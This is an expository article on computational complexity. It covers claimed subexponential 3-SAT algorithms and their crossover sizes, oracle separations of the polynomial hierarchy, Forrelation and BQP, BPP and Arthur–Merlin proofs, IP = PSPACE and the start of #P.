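Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The formula (x OR y) AND (y OR z) has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses share y, so we cannot count each clause separately and multiply the results. The method replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we can vary. Treating the clauses as polynomials and summing over all assignments gives 5 − 2T. At T = 0 this is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only z, so the formula splits into independent parts and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. The sum is linear in T, so its value 3 and slope −2 at T = 1 determine the value 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the sum has a higher degree in T and the splits are imperfect, and most of the work lies in controlling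 both. The best bound comes from a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

None of the collapse theorems applies to the new algorithm, because they require polynomial time or circuits of polynomial size. For a million variables, n log log n / √(log n) is about 706,000 with natural logarithms. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be about 2^706,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every assignment and about 2¹⁹⁹ for the polynomial n¹⁰. A circuit that simulated the algorithm would be far too large to guess in the Karp–Lipton argument. Even a running time of 2^√n would be too slow, since it gives circuits of about 2¹⁰⁰ gates for n = 10,000. Computational Complexity points out that bringing every NP problem below exponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The new algorithm's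 exponent grows almost as fast as n itself.

The algorithms also bring no speed-up at any practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the sizes below which OpenAI's two algorithms try every assignment. Dias and Lima asked the stricter question of when the proved running time falls below 2ⁿ. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared Anthropic's bound with the best earlier algorithms.

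| Algorithm | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | exhaustive search below 2^(10¹⁰) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix | exhaustive search below 2^131,071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, appendix, with a bounded number of clauses per variable | no proved gain over 2ⁿ until n + m has more than a billion binary digits | Dias and Lima |
| Anthropic, with as many clauses as variables | proved gain from about 2^33,858 clauses, or 2⁴²⁰ after improvements | Majdoddin |

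Majdoddin shows, using only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm with the same grid structure as Anthropic's can gain below about 2^6,000 variables on general 3-SAT, where formulas may have any number of clauses. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶, so better constants will not close the gap.

The refutation matters more to theorists, because hundreds of lower bounds assumed the hypothesis. Most of them survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 hypothesis that satisfiability for formulas of length L has no algorithm with running time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. For example, the old hypothesis ruled out finding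 a round trip through all n nodes of a planar graph in 2^(o(√n)) time, while the 1990 hypothesis rules out doing so in 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) time.

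## Random oracles, relative to which the hierarchy is infinite

Nobody has proved that two levels of the hierarchy differ, but researchers have proved it for machines that all have access to the same extra source of information, called an oracle. An oracle A is any function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and a query about the string z returns A(z). If the checkers in the definitions of P, NP and Σₖ can all query A, we get a version of each class relative to A.

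Many proofs carry over to the new classes unchanged, and complexity theorists say such proofs relativize. For example, the proof that the hierarchy collapses if P = NP still works when every algorithm in it can query A.

*Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) constructs one oracle relative to which P = NP and another relative to which P ≠ NP. An oracle that decides QBFs with any number of blocks makes P = NP, because polynomial time with this oracle is enough for everything in PSPACE, and by Savitch's theorem nondeterminism adds nothing. The other oracle, A, makes it hard to decide whether A(z) = 1 for some string z of length n. This question is in NP relative to A, since a single such z is a certificate. But a polynomial-time algorithm can query only a few of the 2ⁿ strings, and if every answer is 0, A could still be 1 on a string it didn't query. A relativizing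 proof therefore can't settle whether P = NP, because its conclusion would have to hold relative to both oracles.

Oracles therefore show which proof methods cannot work. They also replace a question about running time that nobody can answer with an often answerable one about how a computation depends on the oracle's bits. In 1981, Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed looking at a typical oracle instead of a specially built one. A random oracle gets each value A(z) from a separate fair coin flip. Bennett and Gill proved that P, NP and coNP all differ relative to a random oracle with probability 1, meaning that the exceptional oracles have total probability zero. Nobody proved the same for every level of the hierarchy until 2015.

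### From quantifiers to layers of gates

The proofs turn each machine into a circuit that reads the oracle. Take a Σₖ machine and fix its input x. It accepts if

∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … R(x, y₁, …, yₖ) = 1,

where the checker R can query A. The inputs of the circuit are the bits A(z). Its gates may have any number of inputs, NOT occurs only directly at the inputs, and the depth is the number of layers of gates. Istrate (2026), in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*, spells out the translation:

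1. Each "there is" becomes a layer of OR gates, with one wire for every value of the string, and each "for every" becomes a layer of AND gates. This gives k layers.
2. Once all the strings are fixed, R makes a polynomial number of queries, and later queries may depend on earlier answers. Its possible runs form a tree that branches in two at every query.
3. The tree can be written as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each accepting path, or as an AND of ORs, with one OR for each rejecting path.
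4. The translation uses the form whose outer gate matches the last quantifier and merges that gate with the layer above. The result has depth k + 1.

Suppose R first queries A(u), then queries A(v) if the answer was 1 and A(w) if it was 0, and outputs the second answer. The two forms are

(A(u) AND A(v)) OR (NOT A(u) AND A(w)),

(NOT A(u) OR A(v)) AND (A(u) OR A(w)).

On inputs of length n, the circuit's size is 2 to the power of some polynomial in n, because a string of polynomial length has exponentially many possible values. But the oracle has N = 2ⁿ bits for strings of length n, so the circuit's size is only quasipolynomial in N, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in log N.

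To separate two classes, it is then enough to find a function of N bits that a machine of one class can compute but quasipolynomial circuits of the other class's shape cannot. One builds the oracle in stages, taking each machine of the second class in turn and picking a string length too great for any earlier machine to query. The machine's circuit gives the wrong output for at least one table of N bits, and that table becomes part of the oracle.

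### Parity and the switching lemma

The first hard function was parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1. A machine with polynomial memory can compute the parity of all N oracle bits for strings of one length by going through the strings and storing the running parity in a single bit. If circuits of fixed depth and quasipolynomial size cannot compute parity, then relative to some oracle, PSPACE is not contained in the hierarchy.

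Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser discovered this connection in 1981 and proved that such circuits for parity need more than polynomial size, but their bound was too weak. Miklós Ajtai independently proved a stronger bound, which was also too weak. Andrew Yao proved a sufficient bound in 1985, and shortly afterwards Johan Håstad proved the best possible bound with his switching lemma.

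The lemma is about what happens to a formula after a random restriction, which leaves each variable free with probability p and sets the others by fair coin flips. Let the formula be an AND of ORs with at most w literals in each OR. The probability that the restricted formula cannot be written as an OR of ANDs with fewer than s literals each is at most

(5pw)ˢ.

The same holds with AND and OR exchanged. The bound does not depend on the number of ORs, so the lemma applies even to enormous formulas.

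Suppose that a depth-3 circuit, an OR of ANDs of ORs with at most 2⁸⁰ gates, computes the parity of a million variables.

- In the first round, each variable stays free with probability 1/10. A bottom OR is an OR of ANDs with one literal each, so w = 1. With s = 90, the lemma says that a given OR keeps 90 or more literals with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰.
- In the second round, each remaining variable stays free with probability 1/900. Every middle gate is now an AND of ORs with fewer than 90 literals, and 5 × 90/900 is 1/2. The middle gate therefore becomes an OR of ANDs with fewer than 90 literals, again except with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰. These new ORs merge with the OR at the top.

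With 2⁸⁰ gates, the chance of any failure is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.1%. On average, about 111 variables stay free, and the chance of fewer than 90 is roughly 2%. So at least one restriction leaves 90 or more variables free and reduces the circuit to an OR of ANDs with fewer than 90 literals each. But the restricted function is still the parity of the free variables, or its opposite. Each AND leaves out at least one free variable, and flipping that variable changes the parity without changing the AND. This contradiction shows that the circuit needs more than 2⁸⁰ gates.

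For N variables and depth d, the same calculation gives a size of about 2 to the power N^(1/(d−1))/10. At depth 4, with strings of length 1,000, this exponent is about 2³³⁰, while the exponent for a machine that runs for n¹⁰ steps is about 2¹⁰⁰.

### Sipser functions and random projections

Parity lies outside every level, so it cannot separate one level from the next. Separating them takes a function that becomes easy with one more layer of gates. Sipser proposed tree-shaped formulas with alternating layers of AND and OR, in which each variable occurs once. In the simplest balanced example, one OR combines about 710 ANDs, each of ten variables. Each AND is true with probability 1/1,024, so on random inputs the whole formula is true about half the time.

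A Σₖ machine can evaluate such a tree if the tree has k + 1 layers and an OR at the top. The "there is" quantifiers range over the branches at OR gates, and the "for every" quantifiers range over the branches at AND gates. After k choices of branch, the checker queries the few inputs of the bottom-layer gate they lead to. It is harder to show that no Πₖ machine can do the same, meaning that no quasipolynomial-size circuit of depth k + 1 with an AND at the top can evaluate the tree.

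An ordinary random restriction simplifies the opposing circuit, but it also usually turns the Sipser function into a constant. An AND remains undecided only if it has a free variable and none of its other inputs is 0. If 1% of the variables stay free in the example, the expected number of undecided ANDs among the 710 is about 0.14. Håstad designed restrictions that act on whole blocks of variables and remove just one layer of the tree. In 1986 he used them to prove that the hierarchy is infinite relative to some oracle, which answered a question that Baker and colleagues had attributed to Albert Meyer.

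Håstad's restrictions do not produce uniformly random inputs, so they show only that each opposing circuit fails on some input. The random-oracle result requires a proof that each circuit fails on almost half of all inputs. A machine that is right with probability at most 0.51 at each of infinitely many separate lengths has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹ of being right at the first hundred, and probability 0 of being right at every one of them. There are only countably many machines, so with probability 1 they all fail.

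Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015), in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, achieved this by using projections, which can also merge variables. Take an AND of x₁ and x₂ and choose one of these three projections with equal probability:

| Projection | What becomes of x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|
| replace both variables by y | y |
| replace x₁ by y and set x₂ = 1 | y |
| set x₁ = 1 and replace x₂ by y | y |

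In every case the gate becomes the single variable y, and the tree loses a layer but keeps its structure. If y is then 1 with probability 1/4, all four values of the pair (x₁, x₂) are equally likely. The projections in the proof also fix many groups of variables completely, and a switching lemma for projections shows that this simplifies the opposing circuit.

Consider the depth-d Sipser function on n variables. A depth-d circuit of size up to 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) whose top gate is of the opposite type to the function's agrees with it on only slightly more than half of all inputs, and the excess over half shrinks like a small power of 1/n. It follows that, with probability 1, Σₖ and Πₖ differ at every level relative to a random oracle.

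In October 2026 Istrate strengthened the theorem by proving that, relative to a random oracle, every Σₖ contains an infinite set of yes instances with no infinite subset in Πₖ, and every Πₖ contains one with no infinite subset in Σₖ. Such a set is called immune to the class. Immunity is stronger than lying outside the class, because a problem outside a class can still have a large part that is easy.

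The extra step is arithmetic. The Sipser function is 1 on about half of all random tables, and a Πₖ machine agrees with it about half the time. Suppose the machine accepts 10% of the tables and is always right when it accepts. Then it would agree with the function on about 60% of tables, the 10% it accepts and the 50% where the function is 0. Since it agrees on only about half, nearly half of its acceptances must be wrong. The lengths 2, 4, 64, 2²⁴ and so on grow so quickly that what happens at one length does not affect the next, so the argument can be applied to each in turn. The machine therefore either accepts so rarely that it accepts only finitely many inputs, or wrongly accepts infinitely many.

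Istrate also closed a gap that the earlier literature had not addressed. The Σₖ machine needs the number of branches of the top gate, and there was no obvious fast way to compute the number used in 2015. AI assistants that Istrate used as a "virtual referee" identified the problem and suggested an incomplete repair. Istrate completed the repair by rounding the number to one that is easy to compute and showing that this hardly changes the function.

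### Quantum computers and Forrelation

BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It is in PSPACE, but nobody knows whether it is in PH. The circuit translation turns the oracle version of this question into a search for a function of the oracle's bits that is easy for a quantum computer but hard for shallow circuits.

Scott Aaronson proposed a candidate in 2009 called Forrelation. The input consists of two functions f and g from n-bit strings to the values 1 and −1, which the algorithm can query. Their Forrelation is

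forr(f, g) = 2^(−3n/2) · Σ f(x) g(y) (−1)^(x·y),

where the sum runs over all x and y, and x·y is the number of positions in which both strings have a 1. The number measures how well g matches the Fourier transform of f, and it always lies between −1 and 1. Here is an example with n = 2:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of f(x)(−1)^(x·y), with this string as y | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
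| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying the last two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 8, and dividing by 2³ gives a Forrelation of 1. Changing the sign of g everywhere makes the Forrelation −1. If f is instead 1 everywhere, the sums are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the Forrelation with the original g is 1/2.

A quantum computer can query all the strings at once in superposition and apply the Fourier transform to the result. With one query it outputs 1 with probability exactly (1 + forr(f, g))/2. A classical algorithm reads individual values, and in typical hard instances the correlation between any f(x) and any g(y) is only on the order of 2^(−n/2). This explains why a classical algorithm needs many queries, but it does not settle the case of PH, because the corresponding circuits can combine exponentially many oracle bits. *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)* (Aaronson, 2018)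 reports that the question had remained open for 25 years.

Raz and Tal (2018), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, answered it by choosing the random instances differently. They draw N = 2ⁿ numbers from a bell curve and compute their Fourier transform, which gives another N numbers. They then scale all 2N numbers down so that they almost certainly lie between −1 and 1. Aaronson's version kept only the sign of each number, whereas Raz and Tal round a number z to 1 with probability (1 + z)/2 and to −1 otherwise. A circuit can be written as a polynomial in which no variable is squared, and with this rounding the circuit's average output is almost exactly the polynomial's average on the unrounded numbers.

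The proof must still show that this average is close to the circuit's average on fair coin flips. Terms with two variables contribute little, because the correlations are tiny and, by an earlier theorem of Tal's, the total size of a shallow circuit's coefficients is small. For terms with very many variables, the available bounds are too weak. The proof avoids this problem by replacing each draw with the sum of N independent draws, each divided by √N, which has the same distribution as a single draw. In each small step, a term with two variables shrinks by a factor of N and a term with four variables by N². Over all N steps, the terms with two variables add up to about their original size, those with four variables add up to N times less than their original size, and those with more variables shrink even further.

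A shallow circuit of quasipolynomial size can therefore distinguish these instances from coin flips with an advantage of at most 1/√N, up to powers of log N. Raz and Tal show that one quantum query gives an advantage of order 1/log N, and repeating the test raises the probability of success to nearly 1. BQP is therefore not contained in PH relative to a suitable oracle.

The Fourier hierarchy sorts quantum computations by how many layers of Fourier transforms they use. *Oracle Separations in the Fourier Hierarchy* (2026) records that even its second level, which consists of very simple quantum circuits, is not contained in PH relative to an oracle. The quantum-classical polynomial hierarchy has classical strings under the quantifiers and a quantum computer as the checker. Agarwal and Ben-David, in *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy*, proved that it too is infinite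 relative to a random oracle.

Raz and Tal's quantum algorithm has a small chance of error. Girish and Servedio (2025), in *Forrelation is Extremally Hard*, studied the case where the Forrelation is either exactly 1 or exactly −1. One quantum query distinguishes these values with certainty, but a classical randomised algorithm needs at least about 2^(n/4) queries. They conjectured that the true number is about 2^(n/2), and *The Quantumly Fast and the Classically Forrious* (2026) nearly proves this for algorithms that fix all their queries in advance.

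These bounds are on queries, not circuits, and Aaronson pointed out in August 2025 that they left open whether exact Forrelation is outside PH. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, November 2026) proved that a version with the values 1/2 and −1/2 is outside PH. The one-query test outputs 1 with probability p = 3/4 or p = 1/4. Quantum amplification with two more queries changes p into p(3 − 4p)², which is exactly 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. So, relative to an oracle, even quantum computers that never make an error can solve problems outside PH.

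### How much oracle results prove

An oracle that separates two classes is weak evidence that they differ without it. The hierarchy collapses to P relative to the oracle for unlimited QBFs, and Ker-I Ko proved in 1989 that for every k there is an oracle relative to which the hierarchy has exactly k levels. A relativizing proof can therefore show neither that the hierarchy is infinite nor that it stops at any particular level.

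Random oracles looked more trustworthy because they have no structure that could favour one answer. Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever holds relative to a random oracle with probability 1 also holds without an oracle. This is false for interactive proofs, in which a verifier with random coins questions an all-powerful prover. The class IP of problems with such proofs equals PSPACE, so it contains coNP. But Richard Chang and colleagues showed that IP does not contain coNP relative to a random oracle. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it uses the text of a formula, and an oracle has no text. *The Acrobatics of BQP* gives a more extreme case. If the verifier can question several provers who share quantum entanglement, interactive proofs cover every problem whose yes answers a computer can eventually confirm. Relative to a random oracle, they do not even cover all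 problems that ask whether most candidate certificates are valid.

The quantum results have the same weakness. In *Open No More*, Fortnow describes an oracle found by Bouland and colleagues in 2026 that puts BQP outside IP, although BQP is contained in IP without an oracle. Oral and Podder use a single problem and a single oracle to put exact quantum computation outside both IP and PH. Without the oracle, the separation from IP is false. The separation from PH may be true, but the oracle cannot be the reason for believing it.

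Oracle results still reliably rule out some kinds of proof. If ordinary randomised algorithms can solve NP problems, the hierarchy collapses, and this theorem holds relative to every oracle. But according to Aaronson, there is an oracle relative to which quantum computers can count the certificates of any NP problem and the hierarchy is still infinite. Extending the theorem to quantum computers therefore requires a method that does not relativize.

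The random oracle theorem also has a more direct link to the real hierarchy. Ronald Book proved that if the hierarchy collapses relative to a random oracle, it collapses without one. Rossman and colleagues mention Book's theorem as a reason for having wanted an answer. A collapse relative to a random oracle would have refuted the conjecture that the hierarchy is infinite. The converse of Book's theorem is not known, but together with the 2015 result it would prove that the hierarchy is infinite.

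## Algorithms and proofs that use coin tosses

A random oracle gives every machine the same coin flips to look up, while an ordinary randomised algorithm tosses its own coins. These tosses can sometimes replace a quantifier. If a false "for every" claim is sure to fail on most challenges, a single random challenge will usually expose it. But if the claim may fail on only one of 2³⁰⁰ challenges, a random challenge will almost never expose it.

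### Randomised algorithms at the second level

BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a limited chance of error. A problem is in BPP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that, for a random string r of polynomial length, V(x, r) = 1 with probability at least 3/4 when the answer for x is yes, and with probability at most 1/4 when the answer is no.

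One such problem is deciding whether an algebraic circuit, built from additions and multiplications, computes a nonzero polynomial. Multiplying everything out can take exponential time. But a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is zero at only a small share of points, so the algorithm can instead evaluate the circuit at a random point. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) contrasts this with Boolean circuits, for which the corresponding question is NP-complete even with two layers of gates.

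Most experts believe that P = BPP, although nobody has proved it. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) attributes this belief to Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson's theorem that the two classes are equal if some problem solvable in time 2^(O(n)) needs circuits of exponential size. OpenAI's October release proved L = BPL, the analogous equality for logarithmic memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, ranks it among the great conjectures short of P = BPP.

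BPP is in Σ₂, and the proof requires no unproved assumptions. Michael Sipser first proved that BPP is in the polynomial hierarchy, and Péter Gács showed that it is in the second level. Clemens Lautemann then found a short proof, which *Lautemann's Beautiful Proof* (Computational Complexity, 2025) presents.

Suppose an algorithm uses 20 random bits and errs with probability at most 1/4. Running it 49 times and taking the majority answer pushes the error below 1/1,024, at a cost of 980 random bits. Let S be the set of 980-bit strings on which the majority version accepts. S contains almost all strings if the answer is yes and almost none if it is no. To shift a string y by z, flip the bits of y wherever z has a 1, and write the result as z ⊕ y. The answer is yes exactly when

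∃z₁, …, z₉₉ ∀y: at least one of z₁ ⊕ y, …, z₉₉ ⊕ y is in S.

- **If the answer is yes**, choose the 99 shifts at random. For a fixed y, each zᵢ ⊕ y is a random string and misses S with probability below 2⁻¹⁰, so all 99 miss with probability below 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. There are 2⁹⁸⁰ strings y, so the chance that the shifts fail for any of them is below 2⁻¹⁰. Some choice of shifts therefore works for every y.
- **If the answer is no**, each shift brings fewer than 1/1,024 of all strings y into S. Any 99 shifts together cover less than 99/1,024 of them, or about 9.7%, so some y defeats them all.

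Swapping the yes and no answers of a BPP problem gives another BPP problem, so BPP is also in Π₂. In the general version, the proof uses m shifts for an algorithm with m random bits and error 2⁻ⁿ, and the second bound becomes m · 2⁻ⁿ < 1. For m = n³, this inequality is false when n is between 2 and 9. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, must handle such short inputs separately. The bigger obstacle to formalising the argument is proving that the part after the quantifiers runs in polynomial time, a step left out of the 2025 post as too obvious to mention.

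A coin-tossing check adds little to longer claims either. If the final check of a claim with k blocks uses coin tosses, we can replace it with its Σ₂ or Π₂ form, whichever starts with the claim's last quantifier, and merge the two adjacent blocks that share that quantifier. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this leaves at most k + 1 blocks.

BPP even lies in S₂P, the class of problems decided by a contest between two advocates who each submit one string. The yes-advocate submits shifts, the no-advocate submits a list of strings y, and the judge checks whether the shifts cover every y in the list. If the answer is no, any fixed set of shifts covers a random y with probability less than 1/10, so some long enough list defeats every set of shifts.

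*Yet Another Proof that BPP ⊆ PH* (Volkovich, 2026) uses hashing instead of shifts and needs no majority vote. For the algorithm with 20 random bits, a hash function sorts the 2²⁰ possible strings into 256 buckets. If the answer is yes, at least 786,432 strings lead to acceptance. That is an average of at least 3,072 per bucket, so under any hash function some bucket contains at least 2,048 of them. If the answer is no, the average is at most 1,024, and the chance that a random hash function from a suitable family puts at least 2,048 accepting strings into any bucket is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The claim "for every hash function there is a bucket with at least 2,048 accepting strings" has the Π₂ form, and when it is false, nearly every hash function is a counterexample.

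### Arthur, Merlin and two different graphs

László Babai introduced a kind of proof in 1985 that relies on this property. Arthur, a verifier limited to polynomial time, sends a random challenge r. Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power whom Arthur does not trust, sends a response w, and Arthur runs a fast check V(x, r, w), where x is the input. A problem is in the class AM if at least 3/4 of the challenges have a response that Arthur accepts when the answer is yes, and at most 1/4 do when it is no.

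The best-known example concerns graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one produces the other. The renaming is a certificate, so the problem is in NP, but nobody knows of short certificates for non-isomorphism. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive test instead:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, renames its nodes at random and sends the result.
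2. The prover has to name the graph that the verifier picked.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power is always right. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph gives no information about the coin toss, and the prover is right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million.

This is not yet an AM proof, because Arthur's coins are public and the test is worthless if the prover sees the coin. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to avoid secret coins by estimating the size of a set. Take a path and a star, each with four nodes and three links. Renaming the nodes gives 12 versions of the path, each with two symmetries, including the one that moves nothing. The star has four versions with six symmetries each. Each graph therefore gives 24 pairs of a version and a symmetry, and any graph with n nodes gives n! pairs.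 Isomorphic graphs give the same pairs, so two four-node graphs give 24 distinct pairs if they are isomorphic and 48 if they are not.

Merlin therefore has to convince Arthur that there are 48 pairs and not 24. With 48 pairs there are about 255 million sequences of five pairs, compared with about 8 million with 24. Arthur sends a random hash function with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible values and a random target value. Merlin must find a sequence that hashes to the target and supply the renamings that show it is genuine. Such a sequence exists with probability at least 86% if the graphs are not isomorphic, and at most 24% if they are.

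Volkovich proves that AM is contained in Π₂ by using the same buckets, filled with the challenges that have an acceptable response. In the new protocol, the challenge is a hash function, and Merlin has to name a crowded bucket, list challenges from it, and include a response to each. He can do this for every hash function if the answer is yes and for only a few if it is no, so the answer is yes exactly when every hash function has a valid reply, which is a Π₂ claim. AM therefore consists of Π₂ claims with a gap, meaning that when the claim is false, most challenges have no acceptable response.

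### Why graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete

Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if coNP is contained in AM, the hierarchy collapses to its second level. A Σ₂ claim has the form ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1. For a fixed u, ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1 is a coNP claim, so by assumption it has an AM proof. Merlin, the prover, can therefore send u, receive a random challenge from Arthur, the verifier, and respond. The next step is to change this three-message protocol so that Arthur speaks first.

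After the bucket construction, Merlin can answer every challenge about a good u and at most a quarter of the challenges about a bad one. If Arthur sends 55 challenges at once, the probability that Merlin can answer all of them for a given bad u is at most 4⁻⁵⁵ = 2⁻¹¹⁰. If the Σ₂ claim is false, all 2¹⁰⁰ choices of u are bad, so the probability that any of them lets Merlin answer all the challenges is at most 2⁻¹⁰. This bound holds even if Merlin picks u after seeing the challenges, so Arthur can send them first and Merlin can send u with his responses. This is an AM proof, so Σ₂ lies in AM and hence in Π₂, and the hierarchy collapses.

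If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every coNP problem would reduce to graph non-isomorphism and therefore have an AM proof, which would cause the same collapse. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *CSCI 5170* (2016) describes these proofs as interactive refutations, which exist for graph isomorphism but, theorists believe, not for satisfiability.

Algorithms provide separate evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, improved the running time for n nodes from exp(O((log n)³)) to n^(O(log n)). Ignoring the hidden constants and taking logarithms and powers to base two, this reduces the number of steps for n = 1,000 from about 2⁹⁹⁰ to about 2⁹⁹. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every NP problem would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, which would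 be a far greater advance than the recent one on 3-SAT. No polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism is known.

### Games against nature

An AM proof has one random move and one response. In 1983 Christos Papadimitriou studied games with many such moves, in which a disinterested opponent, "nature", moves at random. The problem is to decide whether the player has a strategy that wins with probability at least, say, 1/2. The order of moves still matters. If the player must pick a bit y that differs from nature's random bit x, the player can always win when x is picked first, but has only an even chance when y is picked first.

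Deciding such games is PSPACE-complete. To translate a QBF, let nature set the "for every" variables and add a final coin toss that the player also has to win. The player then wins with probability 1/2 if some strategy beats every sequence of nature's moves, and with a lower probability otherwise. For the upper bound, the depth-first algorithm for ordinary games still works if it takes the maximum at the player's moves and the average at nature's. (If nature makes all the moves, the problem amounts to counting satisfying assignments.)

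However, someone who watches such a game learns very little. If a strategy fails against only one of nature's 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, the chance of winning is 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰¹, which no realistic number of games can distinguish from 1/2. The midpoint game for memory-bounded computations has the same weakness, since an opponent who picks halves at random may have only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of following an error through all 100 rounds.

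### One prover, many random questions

In the interactive proofs that define IP, a polynomial-time verifier questions one untrusted prover over polynomially many rounds. If the answer is yes, some prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 3/4, and if the answer is no, every prover fails with probability at least 3/4. The depth-first evaluation for games against nature also shows that IP lies in PSPACE.

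Lund, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended their method to all of PSPACE, so IP = PSPACE. A verifier who asks a single prover random questions can therefore check any claim that a polynomially long game between two perfect players could decide.

The method turns a formula into a polynomial. "a AND b" becomes ab, "NOT a" becomes 1 − a, and "a OR b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). "For every x" multiplies the values at x = 0 and x = 1, while "there is an x" combines them by the rule for OR. The polynomial agrees with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 and 1, but it also has values at other numbers, such as 5 or 7. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime q.

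For example, "x differs from y" becomes x + y − 2xy. Suppose q = 101 and a dishonest prover defends the false claim that there is a y such that, for every x, x differs from y. The claim's value is 0, but the prover says it is 1.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in y that remains after evaluating "for every x". The correct one is y − y², which is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1 and would expose the prover. The prover sends y instead, which is 1 at y = 1 and passes the check.
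2. The verifier draws y = 5. The prover's polynomial gives 5, but the correct value is 5 − 25 = −20, or 81. The prover now has to defend the value 5.
3. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x at y = 5. The correct one is 5 − 9x, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to −20. The prover sends 5 − 4x, whose values multiply to 5 × 1 = 5.
4. The verifier draws x = 7. The prover's polynomial gives −23, or 78. The verifier computes 7 + 5 − 70 = −58, or 43, directly from the formula and rejects.

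A false polynomial passes a round only if the verifier draws a point where it agrees with the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so the prover's chance of going undetected is at most 2/101 per round and below 4% overall. Random questions work because two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point, whereas two different Boolean formulas may differ on only one assignment.

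Longer formulas need an extra step because each quantifier multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree in the remaining variables. With 100 quantifiers, the degree could reach about 2¹⁰⁰. Alexander Shen's version of the protocol, summarised in *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026), adds rounds that replace squares such as x² with x. This leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps the degree at 2 or below. The number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the formula's length. With 10,000 rounds and a prime near a billion, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability at most about one in 50,000.

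The large number of rounds seems unavoidable. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) notes that interactive proofs with any constant number of messages, at least two, cover only AM. If they covered all of PSPACE, then PSPACE would lie in Π₂ and the hierarchy would collapse. By contrast, Liu proved in November that two quantum messages are enough for all of PSPACE, one fewer than in earlier protocols.

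The prover still has to do the hard computation in this protocol. To find the first polynomial for a formula with 100 variables, an honest prover has to evaluate the rest of the formula, which may require checking 2⁹⁹ assignments for each value of the first variable. With the obvious method, this takes polynomial memory but exponential time. A prover with less time may be unable to prove a true claim, though extra computing power does not help anyone prove a false one. Debate between AI systems replaces the random questions with a second, competing prover, but the computing power the debaters need is a problem there too.

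## Counting solutions

If nature makes all the moves in a game, the chance of winning is the number of winning sequences divided by the number of all sequences. Finding it is a counting problem. Take a formula φ(x, y), where x and y are strings of bits, and compare three questions:

- Is there a solution, meaning a pair (x, y) that makes φ true?
- Is there, for every x, a y that makes φ true?
- How many solutions are there?

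A solution exists exactly when the count is not zero, but the count does not determine whether every x has a y that satisfies the condition. For example, if x and y are single bits, "x differs from y" and "x = 1" both have two solutions. In the first case, each value of x has one solution. In the second, both solutions have x = 1, so no y works for x = 0.

Seinosuke Toda nevertheless proved in 1989 that one exact count is enough to decide the second question or any other claim in the polynomial hierarchy. His method counts the solutions of a different, longer formula.

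### #P and the permanent

Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") in 1979. It consists of the functions that count certificates:

f(x) = the number of strings u with V(x, u) = 1,

where V is a polynomial-time checker and u has polynomial length. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is complete for #P, and so is computing the permanent of a matrix.

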